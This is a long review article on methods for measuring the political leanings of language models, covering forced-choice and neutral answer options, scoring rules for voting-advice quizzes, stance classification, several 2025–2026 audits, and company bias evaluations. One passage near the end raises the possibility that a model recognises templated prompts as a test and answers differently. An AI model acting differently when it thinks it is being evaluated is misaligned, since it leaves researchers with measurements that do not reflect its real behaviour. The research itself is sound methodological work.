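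One weakness of the strict measure for graded preferences is that it checks only whether a curve ever falls. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% throughout counts as coherent even though it does not respond to the improvement at all, while a curve that rises steadily except for a drop from 50% to 48% fails. The version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed on 10.1% of its curves, yet a line that never falls fitted those curves as closely as it did for almost any other model. The researchers had read that model's choices from its token probabilities, so even tiny drops were visible. Part of the difference between models on this measure may therefore come from how gradual their answers are.

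Most curves rose overall, and 77.2% showed a statistically clear trend. The fitted distance between a mild and a severe recession may therefore be trustworthy, but the distance between two neighbouring degrees of severity often isn't. The method would also be harder to apply to many political subjects, because the ladders required a direction that everyone could call an improvement, and people on the left and right disagree about whether a higher carbon tax is an improvement.

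### Policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) uses paired policy choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians made online. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia described each person to a model by age, sex and a number on a left-right scale, and asked the model to choose between the same pairs of proposals. The main comparisons used one model from each of the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families at a temperature of zero.

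Swapping the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices, depending on the model, country and prompt.

The researchers then clarified the description of the person, keeping the proposals and the labels A and B the same. The original prompt gave only the person's number on the scale. The new one added that the lowest number meant extreme left and the highest extreme right. This changed 28.1% of Qwen3 32B's choices in Chile, 20.5% in France and 22.4% in Brazil. Agreement with the real people's choices improved by only three or four percentage points.

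The effect on the fitted scales was larger. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how differently the left and the right valued each proposal, among both real and simulated people. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, the real and simulated differences had a correlation of −0.44 with the bare number and 0.41 with the labelled scale. The first result would have suggested that the model roughly reversed the differences between the Chilean left and right. Adding a few words to the prompt changed the sign of the correlation, so the utilities reflected the prompt as much as the model.

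Here the models were predicting other people's choices, and each simulated person answered each question only once per order, so the size of the changes may not apply to a model's own preferences. But the labelled scale did not remove the order effect. Swapping the proposals still changed 25.5% of the choices in Chile, 37.5% in France and 43.1% in Brazil. The figures for France and Brazil were both higher than under any earlier prompt.

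### The same answers, summarised differently

Fitted utilities are estimated entirely from forced choices, though they are often presented as the alternative to forced choice. For example, a model might be asked to choose between two policies 20 times, ten times in each order, and answer "A" every time. A researcher who keeps only one answer would report a preference for whichever policy came first. One who averages the two orders would report a tie, and one who compares the letters would report a habit of answering "A". Their reports differ because they summarize the same forced-choice data in different ways.

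The complaint that binary answers hide strength therefore applies mainly to studies that keep a single answer per question, and less to those that fit a scale to many answers. Publishing the counts for every pair in each order could resolve much of the remaining dispute, because readers could then check for cycles, mixtures of rankings, and models that choose the same letter whichever option it labels. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a model forced to pick "A" or "B" may have had no preference to report, and if the format did not allow that answer, no summary of the data can recover it.

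## Letting models answer "equal", "it depends" or nothing

Because a model may have no preference between the choices offered, researchers have tried adding a neutral answer such as "equal", an "it depends" answer, and an option to decline. In the earlier choice between a higher minimum wage and a tax credit, "equal" records indifference, and "it depends" records a ranking that depends on details the question leaves out. Declining leaves open whether the model has a preference.

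The midpoint of a scale can stand for any of these. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that research on people suggests a middle category can add ambiguity instead of recording neutrality, and that offering "maybe" is not the same as offering a right not to answer. Follow-up questions can help to separate these meanings, because a different change in the question should affect each one.

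| What a middle answer may mean | What should change it |
|---|---|
| Indifference: both policies have the same value | A small improvement to either policy |
| Uncertainty: the respondent doesn't know what the policies would do | Information about their effects |
| Ambiguity: the question leaves out something that matters | Stating the missing detail |
| Avoidance: the respondent leans one way but won't show it | A new instruction or setting, with the policies unchanged |

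A model may also habitually pick whichever option looks most cautious, and these changes won't necessarily affect that. Researchers can check for this habit by including a few comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a wage rise against the same rise with more paperwork.

### Sixteen values and two extra answers

Mahajan and colleagues tested how extra answer options change a measured ranking, using 24 models and 16 values. The values, which include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their own models. They are not political, so the results may not carry over to questions about taxes or immigration.

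Each model's answers produced two rankings of the values. One came from 1,200 abstract questions about which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict, with every pair presented in both orders and five wordings. The other came from 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial, in which the model chose between two actions. A language model had labeled the values supporting each action, so each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, turned these wins and losses into a ranking.

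In the forced version of either task, the model had to pick one of the two sides. The expanded version added "equal" and "it depends / cannot decide". Mahajan and colleagues then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_v$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $v$, and $n$ is the number of values, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 between two rankings means that a value's rank typically differs by almost six places, only slightly less than the six or seven expected if the rankings were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.7, it typically differs by three or four.

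| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models often used the extra answers. In the abstract comparisons, each model gave a neutral answer ("equal" or "it depends") between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The models differed more on the dilemmas. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly kept choosing an action, the 8B Mistral models almost always gave neutral answers, and Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

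Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced answers often hide uncertainty or indifference, and that allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons filters out weak answers. More capable models also had higher correlations in this condition. Across the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary measure of capability, the relationship between capability and correlation was 0.58. With forced answers in both tasks it was −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero.

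### What happens when neutral answers drop out

Mahajan and colleagues discarded every neutral answer before ranking the values. The rise in correlation therefore describes only the comparisons on which a model gave a non-neutral answer, at most about half of them. Clear cases should predict behaviour better than a mixture of clear and unclear ones. Discarding neutral answers is useful for finding a model's dependable priorities, but the higher correlation doesn't show that the model has a dependable ranking of all 16 values.

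Discarding neutral answers can also distort the ranking. Suppose a model prefers privacy to creativity and adaptability but answers neutrally when privacy is compared with any other value. Privacy then has a win rate of 100%. If the model prefers truthfulness to 13 of the 14 values other than privacy, and prefers the remaining one to truthfulness, truthfulness has a win rate of 93% and ranks below privacy, even though the model was neutral between the two.

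To test how much the neutral option itself contributes, researchers could discard the forced answers that changed with the wording or the order of the values. If the correlation rose as much as it did with the neutral option, the option would mainly be a quick way to find unstable answers, which repeated forced questions can also find. If it rose less, the option would be recording something that the forced answers don't contain.

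The size of the rise for any one model is also uncertain. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 values typically differ from zero by about 0.26, so Llama's 0.2 is compatible with no relationship, while 0.7 is not. The fact that the correlation rose across models is better evidence than Llama's large gain.

The correlation may have fallen in the last condition simply because too little data remained. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers, but a model just below that limit would have taken a side in only about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. Thirty choices are too few to rank 16 values reliably. If the rankings were largely due to chance, their correlations would be scattered around zero, with some negative, which is roughly what the researchers found. They acknowledge that the remaining choices are a weak signal. A researcher could separate the two explanations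 by drawing an equally small sample from the forced dilemmas and checking whether the correlation falls as far.

Scarce data can't explain why the models gave so many neutral answers. Mahajan and colleagues take them as a sign of weak, indeterminate or context-sensitive preferences. That is plausible for the abstract comparisons, since whether privacy should give way to protection depends on the case. A dilemma describes a specific case, so there is less reason to answer "it depends". A model that still answers this way almost every time may be avoiding the choice. The label "it depends / cannot decide" makes this harder to judge, because it combines a request for details with an inability to choose.

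In another experiment, the researchers put each model's own ranking, taken from the expanded abstract comparisons, into its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly. This often lowered the correlation between the ranking and the model's choices in the dilemmas, and did so consistently for the Claude models. Instructions may be a poor way to impose 16 priorities. But the values attached to each action in the dilemmas may also be a poor guide to why a model chooses it, in which case the correlation would not be close to 1 even for a model with a perfectly settled ranking.

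Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them. "Equal" is easy to model because it can count as half a win for each side. "It depends" has no such natural score. A model might give that answer because it prefers privacy in hospitals and security at airports, and scoring it as a tie would hide both preferences.

### Measuring avoidance before lean

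Wachter and colleagues keep the cases where a model avoids answering and analyse them separately. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, such as one saying that government should put opportunities for growth ahead of economic equality, and asked six models how much they agreed with each one. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3.2 1B, and four versions of these that the researchers had fine-tuned and instructed to be liberal or conservative.

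The models replied to each statement 105 times in free text. Another language model, Mistral Small, graded each reply on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or marked it "prefer not to answer". The researchers then used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates a respondent's position and the properties of each question together.

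Their first stage estimates avoidance. If $\theta$ is a respondent's general tendency to avoid political statements, the probability that it avoids statement $i$ is

$$P_i(\text{avoid}) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_i(\theta-\beta_i)}}$$

The threshold $\beta_i$ is the tendency at which avoidance becomes as likely as an answer. The weight $\alpha_i$ describes how sharply the statement separates respondents that avoid politics from those that don't. With a threshold of 0 and a weight of 2, respondents at −1 and 1 avoid the statement 12% and 88% of the time. With a weight of 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the statement reveals much less about either of them. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow probabilities below 0 or above 1.)

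The second stage leaves out the avoided replies and estimates lean from the rest. As in the rating model that Okada and colleagues used, each step between grades has its own threshold, so the steps need not be equal. Statements again have different weights. The liberal and conservative versions should fall at opposite ends of the resulting scale.

| Model | Ordinary version | Liberal version | Conservative version |
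|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, replies avoided | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, replies avoided | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Both off-the-shelf models had political lean scores between those of their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models, particularly ChatGPT, are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies reported, because they mostly avoid taking a stance.

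The avoidance rates are high, which is consistent with GPT-3.5 giving almost no usable compass answers when nobody forced it to choose. But they are weak evidence of political lean, because a model can avoid 93% of statements and answer the other 7% entirely from the left. ChatGPT took a side in about eight replies per run of 105 statements, and those were probably not a random selection, since a model may be most likely to answer where nearly everyone agrees. A score between those of two deliberately partisan models is also weak evidence of balance, because a model could be well to the left of most Americans and still fall to the right of one whose instructions call for progressive values. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias only relative to the models they chose for comparison.

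Mistral's categories include one for avoided answers but none for neutral ones, so a reply that weighed both sides or asked for details had no obvious place except "prefer not to answer". Some of the 92.55% may therefore be "equal" or "it depends". The statistics are also less reliable than they look. The researchers aimed for at least five respondents per statement and reached 630 by counting each run as one, but 105 runs of one model are much more alike than 105 people.

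Finally, the conclusion about off-the-shelf models is based on only two models, one old and one very small. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and its main contribution is the method. Newer models that do answer can lean left on one set of questions and not on another. Barmettler's contrast between the Smartvote questionnaire and real referenda also holds for eight flagship models. The average rank correlation between how far right a party stands and how much the models agreed with it was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda, though the referendum correlation was not statistically clear for any single model. Neither task measured avoidance, but this inconsistency is another reason, besides a high rate of avoidance, to distrust a claim of general bias.

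### How half points shrink a lean

In voting advice quizzes, a neutral answer leaves the gap between two opposed parties unchanged, because each gets half a point. Take the statements on which two parties hold opposite positions. If a model answers neutral on a share $n$ of these statements, and sides with the first party in a share $q$ of its other answers, that party's lead is

$$\text{lead} = (1-n)(2q-1)$$

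A model that is neutral on 80% of the statements and sides with the first party on the rest gives that party a lead of 20 points. A model that is never neutral and sides with the first party 60% of the time gives it the same lead.

In the 2025 version of their study, Batzner and colleagues published both the usual match score and a stricter one that counts only identical answers. Doubling the difference between the two gives the share of statements that earned half a point. The statements that earned neither a full nor a half point are outright contradictions.

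| Model and party | Usual match | Same answer | Half a point | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the Greens | 75.8% | 60.9% | 29.8% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o and the AfD | 34.6% | 19.5% | 30.2% | 50.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and the Greens | 63.4% | 27.0% | 72.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and the AfD | 45.8% | 5.5% | 80.6% | 13.9% |
| Claude 2.1 and the Greens | 56.8% | 13.6% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
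| Claude 2.1 and the AfD | 51.2% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

By the usual match, the Greens lead the AfD by 41 points for GPT-4o and by 18 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lead is smaller for Claude mainly because it takes sides less often, not because it divides its answers more evenly between the parties. If we set aside the half points, both models contradicted the AfD in about 72% of the remaining cases, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost never contradicted the Greens.

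Claude 2.1 answered neutral so often that its scores barely reflect its positions. A respondent that always answers neutral gets 50% agreement with every party, plus half the share of statements on which that party was neutral. Small differences between the parties' scores may therefore mostly reflect how often each party answered neutral. Batzner and colleagues compared their models with an always-neutral respondent and a random one, and warned that neither is politically neutral.

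Temperature matters more for such a model. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, Claude 2.1's match changed by 5.5 points with the Greens and by 4.6 points in the opposite direction with the AfD. The other five models' scores changed by at most 1.5 points. In the 2024 version of the study, at a temperature of 1, Batzner and colleagues reported a match of 63.4% with the Greens and 43.7% with the AfD, a lead of 20 points instead of 6. This would be expected if Claude 2.1's most likely answer was usually neutral and its second most likely was left-leaning, since the second choice can appear only at the higher temperature.

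Neutral answers also complicate comparisons between languages. Exler and colleagues scored seven models on an axis where 0% is the centre of the German parliament and 100% is as far left as possible. The models averaged 13.5% when the Wahl-O-Mat statements were in German and 15.0% when they were in English. Most models gave fewer neutral answers in English, and Exler and colleagues infer that this trend reflects a political preference that depends on language. But fewer neutral answers would push the score away from the centre even if the models' leanings stayed the same. For one model, Simplescaling S1, the extra definite answers were mostly rejections, which suggests a tendency to reject statements at least as much as a change of politics.

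The finding that larger models are further left may have a similar weakness. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) used the quiz for the 2024 European election in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* and found that larger models were closer to left-wing parties, while smaller ones often stayed neutral, especially in English. If small models choose "neutral" more often, that alone will move their scores nearer the centre. A fair comparison would report the share of neutral answers separately from the split among definite answers.

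A model's "neutral" may not mean the same as a party's. In the Munich study of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek that SCE summarised, the models chose "neutral" more often than the parties did. A party has to settle on an official answer before an election, so its "neutral" is a public position, whereas a model's may be only a disclaimer, especially where researchers record refusals as neutral, as Batzner and colleagues did.

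### Does removing "neutral" move models to the left?

The 2024 version of Batzner and colleagues' paper credits Röttger and colleagues with observing that a binary choice tends to bring models closer to left-wing parties. Röttger and colleagues did not test this. They used the Political Compass Test, which never offers a neutral option and doesn't compare respondents with parties. Their closest result is that two models gave more left-wing answers in multiple choice than in free text, but they asked the models to take a side in both formats. Batzner and colleagues' 2025 version no longer contains the claim.

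Removing the neutral option could still have such an effect, and we can estimate its size from the scoring rule. In the first Wahl-O-Mat study, ChatGPT gave 13 neutral answers, and on the other 25 statements the Greens earned 82% of the available points and the AfD 30%. If ChatGPT had divided the 13 in the same way, its overall matches would also have been 82% and 30%, and the Greens' lead would have grown from 34 points to 52 without any change in ChatGPT's leaning. If it had split the 13 evenly between the two parties, the lead would have stayed about the same. Only an experiment that gives a model the same statements with and without "neutral" can show which is closer to the truth.

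In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ran a similar experiment on a different subject. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, from forced choices, that models value lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral option had helped produce this ranking. They compared every pair of countries in both directions, once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint and once on a four-point scale without it. A ranking appeared on the four-point scale, but the countries' scores were more nearly uniform on the five-point scale.

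The result shows that the answer options can determine whether a study reports a ranking, but not which scale is right. The four-point scale may have created preferences between countries that the model didn't have, or the midpoint may have hidden slight ones. Repeated tests could help distinguish these explanations, because a ranking created by the format should change when researchers reword the question or relabel the options, while a slight preference should keep its direction. Researchers would still have to report that preference as slight, since the model chose the midpoint when it was available.

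## Comparing test scores with what models write about politics

Most people ask chatbots for explanations, essays or social media posts, not for answers to questionnaires. Researchers can study such texts by stance classification, in which a person or another language model reads each text and records its position on an issue. The simplest versions sort texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". Graded versions also record how one-sided a text is. The Swedish election study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to give each text one of five labels, from "only pro" for a text that mentions no opposing argument to "only con", or to mark it as a refusal.

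The labels describe how slanted a text is, not how strongly the model prefers a position. A campaign leaflet presents one side whoever writes it, so a one-sided text may reflect the request more than the writer. An average slant also combines how slanted the texts are with how often they are slanted. Suppose "only pro" counts as 2, "mostly pro" as 1 and a balanced text as 0. One model writes ten essays that favour a higher minimum wage but mention its costs. Another writes five that only praise it and five that are balanced. Both models average 1, and neither average shows how much more the model values the minimum wage than a tax credit.

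People can also score models' answers for slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Disagreement with the answers might lead Republicans to call them left-leaning, but it wouldn't explain why Democrats did too.

### Two sets of statements, one classifier

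In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) used stance classification to check the Political Compass Test. They object that the test's makers have documented little about how they developed and tested its propositions, and that some propositions are loaded or irrelevant, like the one about astrology. For comparison, they took political items from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades to measure attitudes. The test and the questionnaire together supplied 89 statements.

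Each statement came in three versions: the original, a rewording, and one that expressed the opposite political view. The researchers asked about each version in ten ways, nine open-ended and one asking for a rating from 1 to 5. Eleven models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral and GPT families answered every prompt three times, producing 88,110 responses.

An off-the-shelf classifier did badly on these answers, so the researchers trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled. It then scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but only after they dropped the answers it was unsure about, roughly a third of the data. If most of those were hedged, dropping them would have made the models look more decisive.

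Let $A_L$ and $D_L$ be the shares of answers that agree and disagree with left-wing statements, and $A_R$ and $D_R$ the same for right-wing ones. The score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

The score runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for a political leaning. A model that is neutral on everything also scores zero, and weak agreement counts as much as strong agreement.

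No model was clearly right-wing. The versions trained to follow instructions leaned further left than those trained only to predict text, which mostly scored near zero. GPT-4 stayed close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both sets of statements, but further on the compass. The compass also produced larger cultural scores for both versions of Mistral and one version of Llama. The conclusion that the compass exaggerates the bias of some models is based on these differences.

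The two sets still ranked the models in a similar order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.6 for cultural issues and 0.71 for economic ones. Eleven models form 55 pairs. Ignoring ties, the two sets put about 44 of those pairs in the same order on cultural issues and about 47 on economic ones. Compass scores were therefore better evidence of which models leaned further left than of how far each one leaned.

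Both sets of statements went through the same prompts and the same classifier, so the exaggeration comes from the compass's propositions rather than its answer options, and the result is not evidence against forced choice. Calling this exaggeration treats the survey items as the standard. They are better documented, but they were written for people, and Faulborn and colleagues had no third measure to show which set better predicts what a model writes elsewhere.

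Their own example shows how much a model's apparent politics depend on the choice of statement. GPT-3.5 agreed with a compass proposition that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a survey item that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Many people would accept both. On this pair alone, GPT-3.5 would look further right on the compass than on the survey, so the example illustrates sensitivity to framing but not the exaggerated left-wing score.

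Format affected the scores. The one prompt that asked for a rating produced scores that differed considerably from the average of the open prompts, though in no consistent direction. Similarly, two models in 2024 often took different sides in multiple choice than in free text. But scores also varied among the open prompts. The text-predicting version of Llama 7B leaned moderately left when the researchers asked for its opinion and strongly right when they asked it to respond to the statement. The instruction-following models, except for GPT-3.5, varied less.

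### Rozado's combined ranking

If every measure has its own faults, a researcher can combine several and hope that the faults differ. David Rozado's earlier work relied on political tests, but his report *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, used them as only one of four measures.

The first measure compared vocabulary. Rozado collected 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "illegal immigrants". The models then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado compared their use of these terms with each party's. For the second measure, GPT-4o mini labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated the sentiment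 towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists. The fourth averaged results from three political tests, including the compass, which each model took ten times.

On average, the conversational models came out left of centre on all four measures. That agreement is more persuasive than agreement among 11 questionnaires, because word counts and multiple-choice answers are unlikely to share the same faults. Rozado also checked the vocabulary measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' politics. But Rozado acknowledges that Democratic terms may be more common in everyday English, which would shift every model's score to the left.

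Models trained only to predict text scored near the centre on the tests, but their writing leaned mildly left. Rozado suggests that these models answer test questions incoherently, in which case their central scores don't indicate moderate views.

To combine the measures, Rozado converted each to standard scores and averaged the four. If $x_m$ is model $m$'s result on one measure, $\bar x$ the average over all models and $s$ their standard deviation, the standard score is

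$$z_m = \frac{x_m - \bar x}{s}$$

This puts word frequencies and test scores on one scale, but subtracting the average removes the neutral point. A combined score therefore shows how a model compares with the others in the study, not how far it is from political balance. Among the conversational models, the small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by Grok. GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 were among the most biased. Rozado notes that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking.

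### An American and a Swedish audit

Two 2026 audits of newer models reached apparently opposite conclusions. In June, the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

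Every share in that test is close to a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the test probably had about 30 questions. If so, a share of 43% has a standard error of nine points, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 (43%) and Grok 4.3 (40%) could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (7%) is far too large to be due to chance.

The Swedish study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, collected its texts in July and August, before the September election. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting advice quizzes and added ten of their own. They inserted each proposal into 77 writing requests, such as a policy brief or a tweet, in neutral, positive and negative forms. Six models received every prompt once, at a temperature of zero, making 148,302 attempts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*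 (2026) reports that Grok was the exception.

The table compares the five companies that appear in both audits. Its last two columns give the number of Swedish issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts in the neutral form received the label.

| Company | American test: only left-leaning arguments | Swedish study: mostly neutral texts | Swedish study: mostly "only pro" texts |
|---|---|---|---|
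| OpenAI | 80% | 77 issues | 2 issues |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 issues | 38 issues |
| Anthropic | 43% | 31 issues | 21 issues |
| xAI | 40% | 9 issues | 50 issues |
| Google | 7% | 43 issues | 27 issues |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. This may be partly because the tests used different versions of it, as only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 were included in both. But the country, the task and the scoring rule also differed, and each could have affected the results.

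What counts as left or right depends on the country. GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer healthcare system, which is a left-wing demand in the United States. In Sweden, where taxes already pay for most healthcare, the same view would hardly distinguish one party from another. The Swedish researchers point to an earlier American study with similar writing requests, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Because the tasks were similar, that comparison is the best evidence that the political setting accounts for some of the difference.

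The Swedish task also gave the models a direction to follow. The Washington Post asked questions and let the models choose their arguments, while the Swedish requests named a proposal. The study's example of a neutral request, translated into English, asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. In the neutral condition, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues.

On a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (supportive), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although someone who favours one would usually oppose the other. They also averaged +0.63 on prison sentences for children. These models seem to have supported whichever proposal they were given. Because the list mixes left-wing and right-wing proposals, supporting all of them moves a model's score towards the political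 centre.

Grok differed from the other models on these issues, and its texts took the conservative side on both the third legal gender (−0.46) and the repeal (+1.92). It was also much more favourable than the others to making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03). Differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores, because all six received the same requests.

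### How the Swedish scoring rule favours the middle

For each of the 97 proposals with known party positions, the researchers compared a model's average stance $b_i$ with the party's position $p_i$, which is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The distance between model and party is

$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97}|b_i - p_i|$$

If a model always wrote neutral texts, every $b_i$ would be 0, and its distance from a party would be the average size of the party's positions, which is always between 1 and 2. All 48 published distances are between 1.45 and 1.92. The Social Democrats were the closest party to every model, but any model that writes mild texts will be close to a party that often answers "agree" instead of "completely agree". Claude's distance was 1.72 from both the Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, which are at opposite ends of Swedish politics.

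A real leaning also produces only small gaps. Suppose all of a model's stances have the same size $c$, no greater than 1, and it takes a party's side on a share $q$ of the proposals. Then

$$D = \overline{|p|} - c(2q-1)$$

where $\overline{|p|}$ is the average size of the party's positions. With $c = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, the model is 0.2 closer to the party than a neutral model would be. It is 0.2 further from an equally emphatic party that disagrees with the first on everything. A model that sides with one party on 70% of proposals and with its opponent on 30% would thus show a gap of only 0.4.

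DeepSeek's largest gap between any two parties was 0.37, and no model's gaps remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model clearly prefers a party. The data support that conclusion but don't show that the models are balanced, because a model that often wrote neutral texts or supported parties indiscriminately would also produce small gaps.

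The American rule has the opposite tendency. It highlights one-sided answers, so a model can look left-leaning even if it usually presents both sides, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in 57% of its answers. It also treats equal coverage as the ideal on every question. When models were asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, which the rule counts as balance. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that leaves them out is not necessarily partisan.

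### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade their own models

The companies that train chatbots also grade the text their models write. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) explains that the company does not rely on multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass because they cover a small part of everyday use and overlook how bias can emerge in realistic conversations. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative.

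GPT-5 in reasoning mode graded the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so part of any score reflects the strictness of the grading.

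This score measures the amount of bias but not its direction. A model that always favoured the left could get the same score as one that always favoured the right, or one that flattered every user. OpenAI does report that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show signs of political bias. The figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one in ten political replies showed signs of bias.

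Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compares how a model treats opposite requests, for example to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and detailed. The evaluation used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly American, and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. The paper does not discuss multiple-choice tests.

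Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of pairs even-handedly, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the differences among the first four negligible. It also measured how often the models refused and how often their replies acknowledged opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did most often, at 46%. Some models ran with their companies' standing instructions and others without, which Anthropic found can noticeably change the results.

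A model can pass this test and still lean to one side by default. For example, a model might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, but give only the arguments against it when a user asks a neutral question. It would get full marks on Anthropic's test and count as left-leaning in the Washington Post's. GPT-5's high score is therefore compatible with the lopsided answers of its successor, GPT-5.5.

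The Swedish study's positive and negative prompts provide a similar outside check. The models wrote mainly supportive texts 83% to 93% of the time when the request called a proposal a good idea, and mainly critical texts 97% to 99% of the time when it called the proposal a bad idea. They would argue either side, though slightly less reliably in favour. Because the proposals point in different political directions, this gap doesn't show whether the models lean left or right.

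Anthropic has continued to report on this subject. For example, its June 2026 model documentation includes one evaluation of political bias and even-handedness and another of election integrity.

### Requests that bring their own slant

Wording still affects results when researchers move from questionnaires to free text. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared two ways of producing realistic requests. One inserted a topic into a fixed template, as the Swedish study did. The other had Claude Opus 4.8 write complete prompts, using real ones from chat logs as examples. Each method produced 2,700 prompts on three policy issues and three international conflicts, covering requests for writing, information and opinions.

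The two kinds of prompt gave systematically different stance estimates for the same model, topic and user position. The difference was clearest with neutral prompts, where templates overstated how far the model leaned in the direction of the inserted phrase. This is expected given the Swedish models that supported two conflicting gender proposals.

Three people and three language models also ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. The people gave real prompts an average rank of 1.25, model-written ones 1.26 and templated ones 1.53. The language models separated the templated prompts from the rest even more sharply, and agreed with one another much more than the people did. A model might therefore recognise a templated prompt as a test and answer differently. Chalkidis did not test this. The same concern applies at least as much to a questionnaire with numbered options.

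The September 2026 study *Framing the Narrative* tested how wording affects both ratings and free text. It gave ten models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys. In one condition, it changed only a politically loaded term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In another, it built a premise into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

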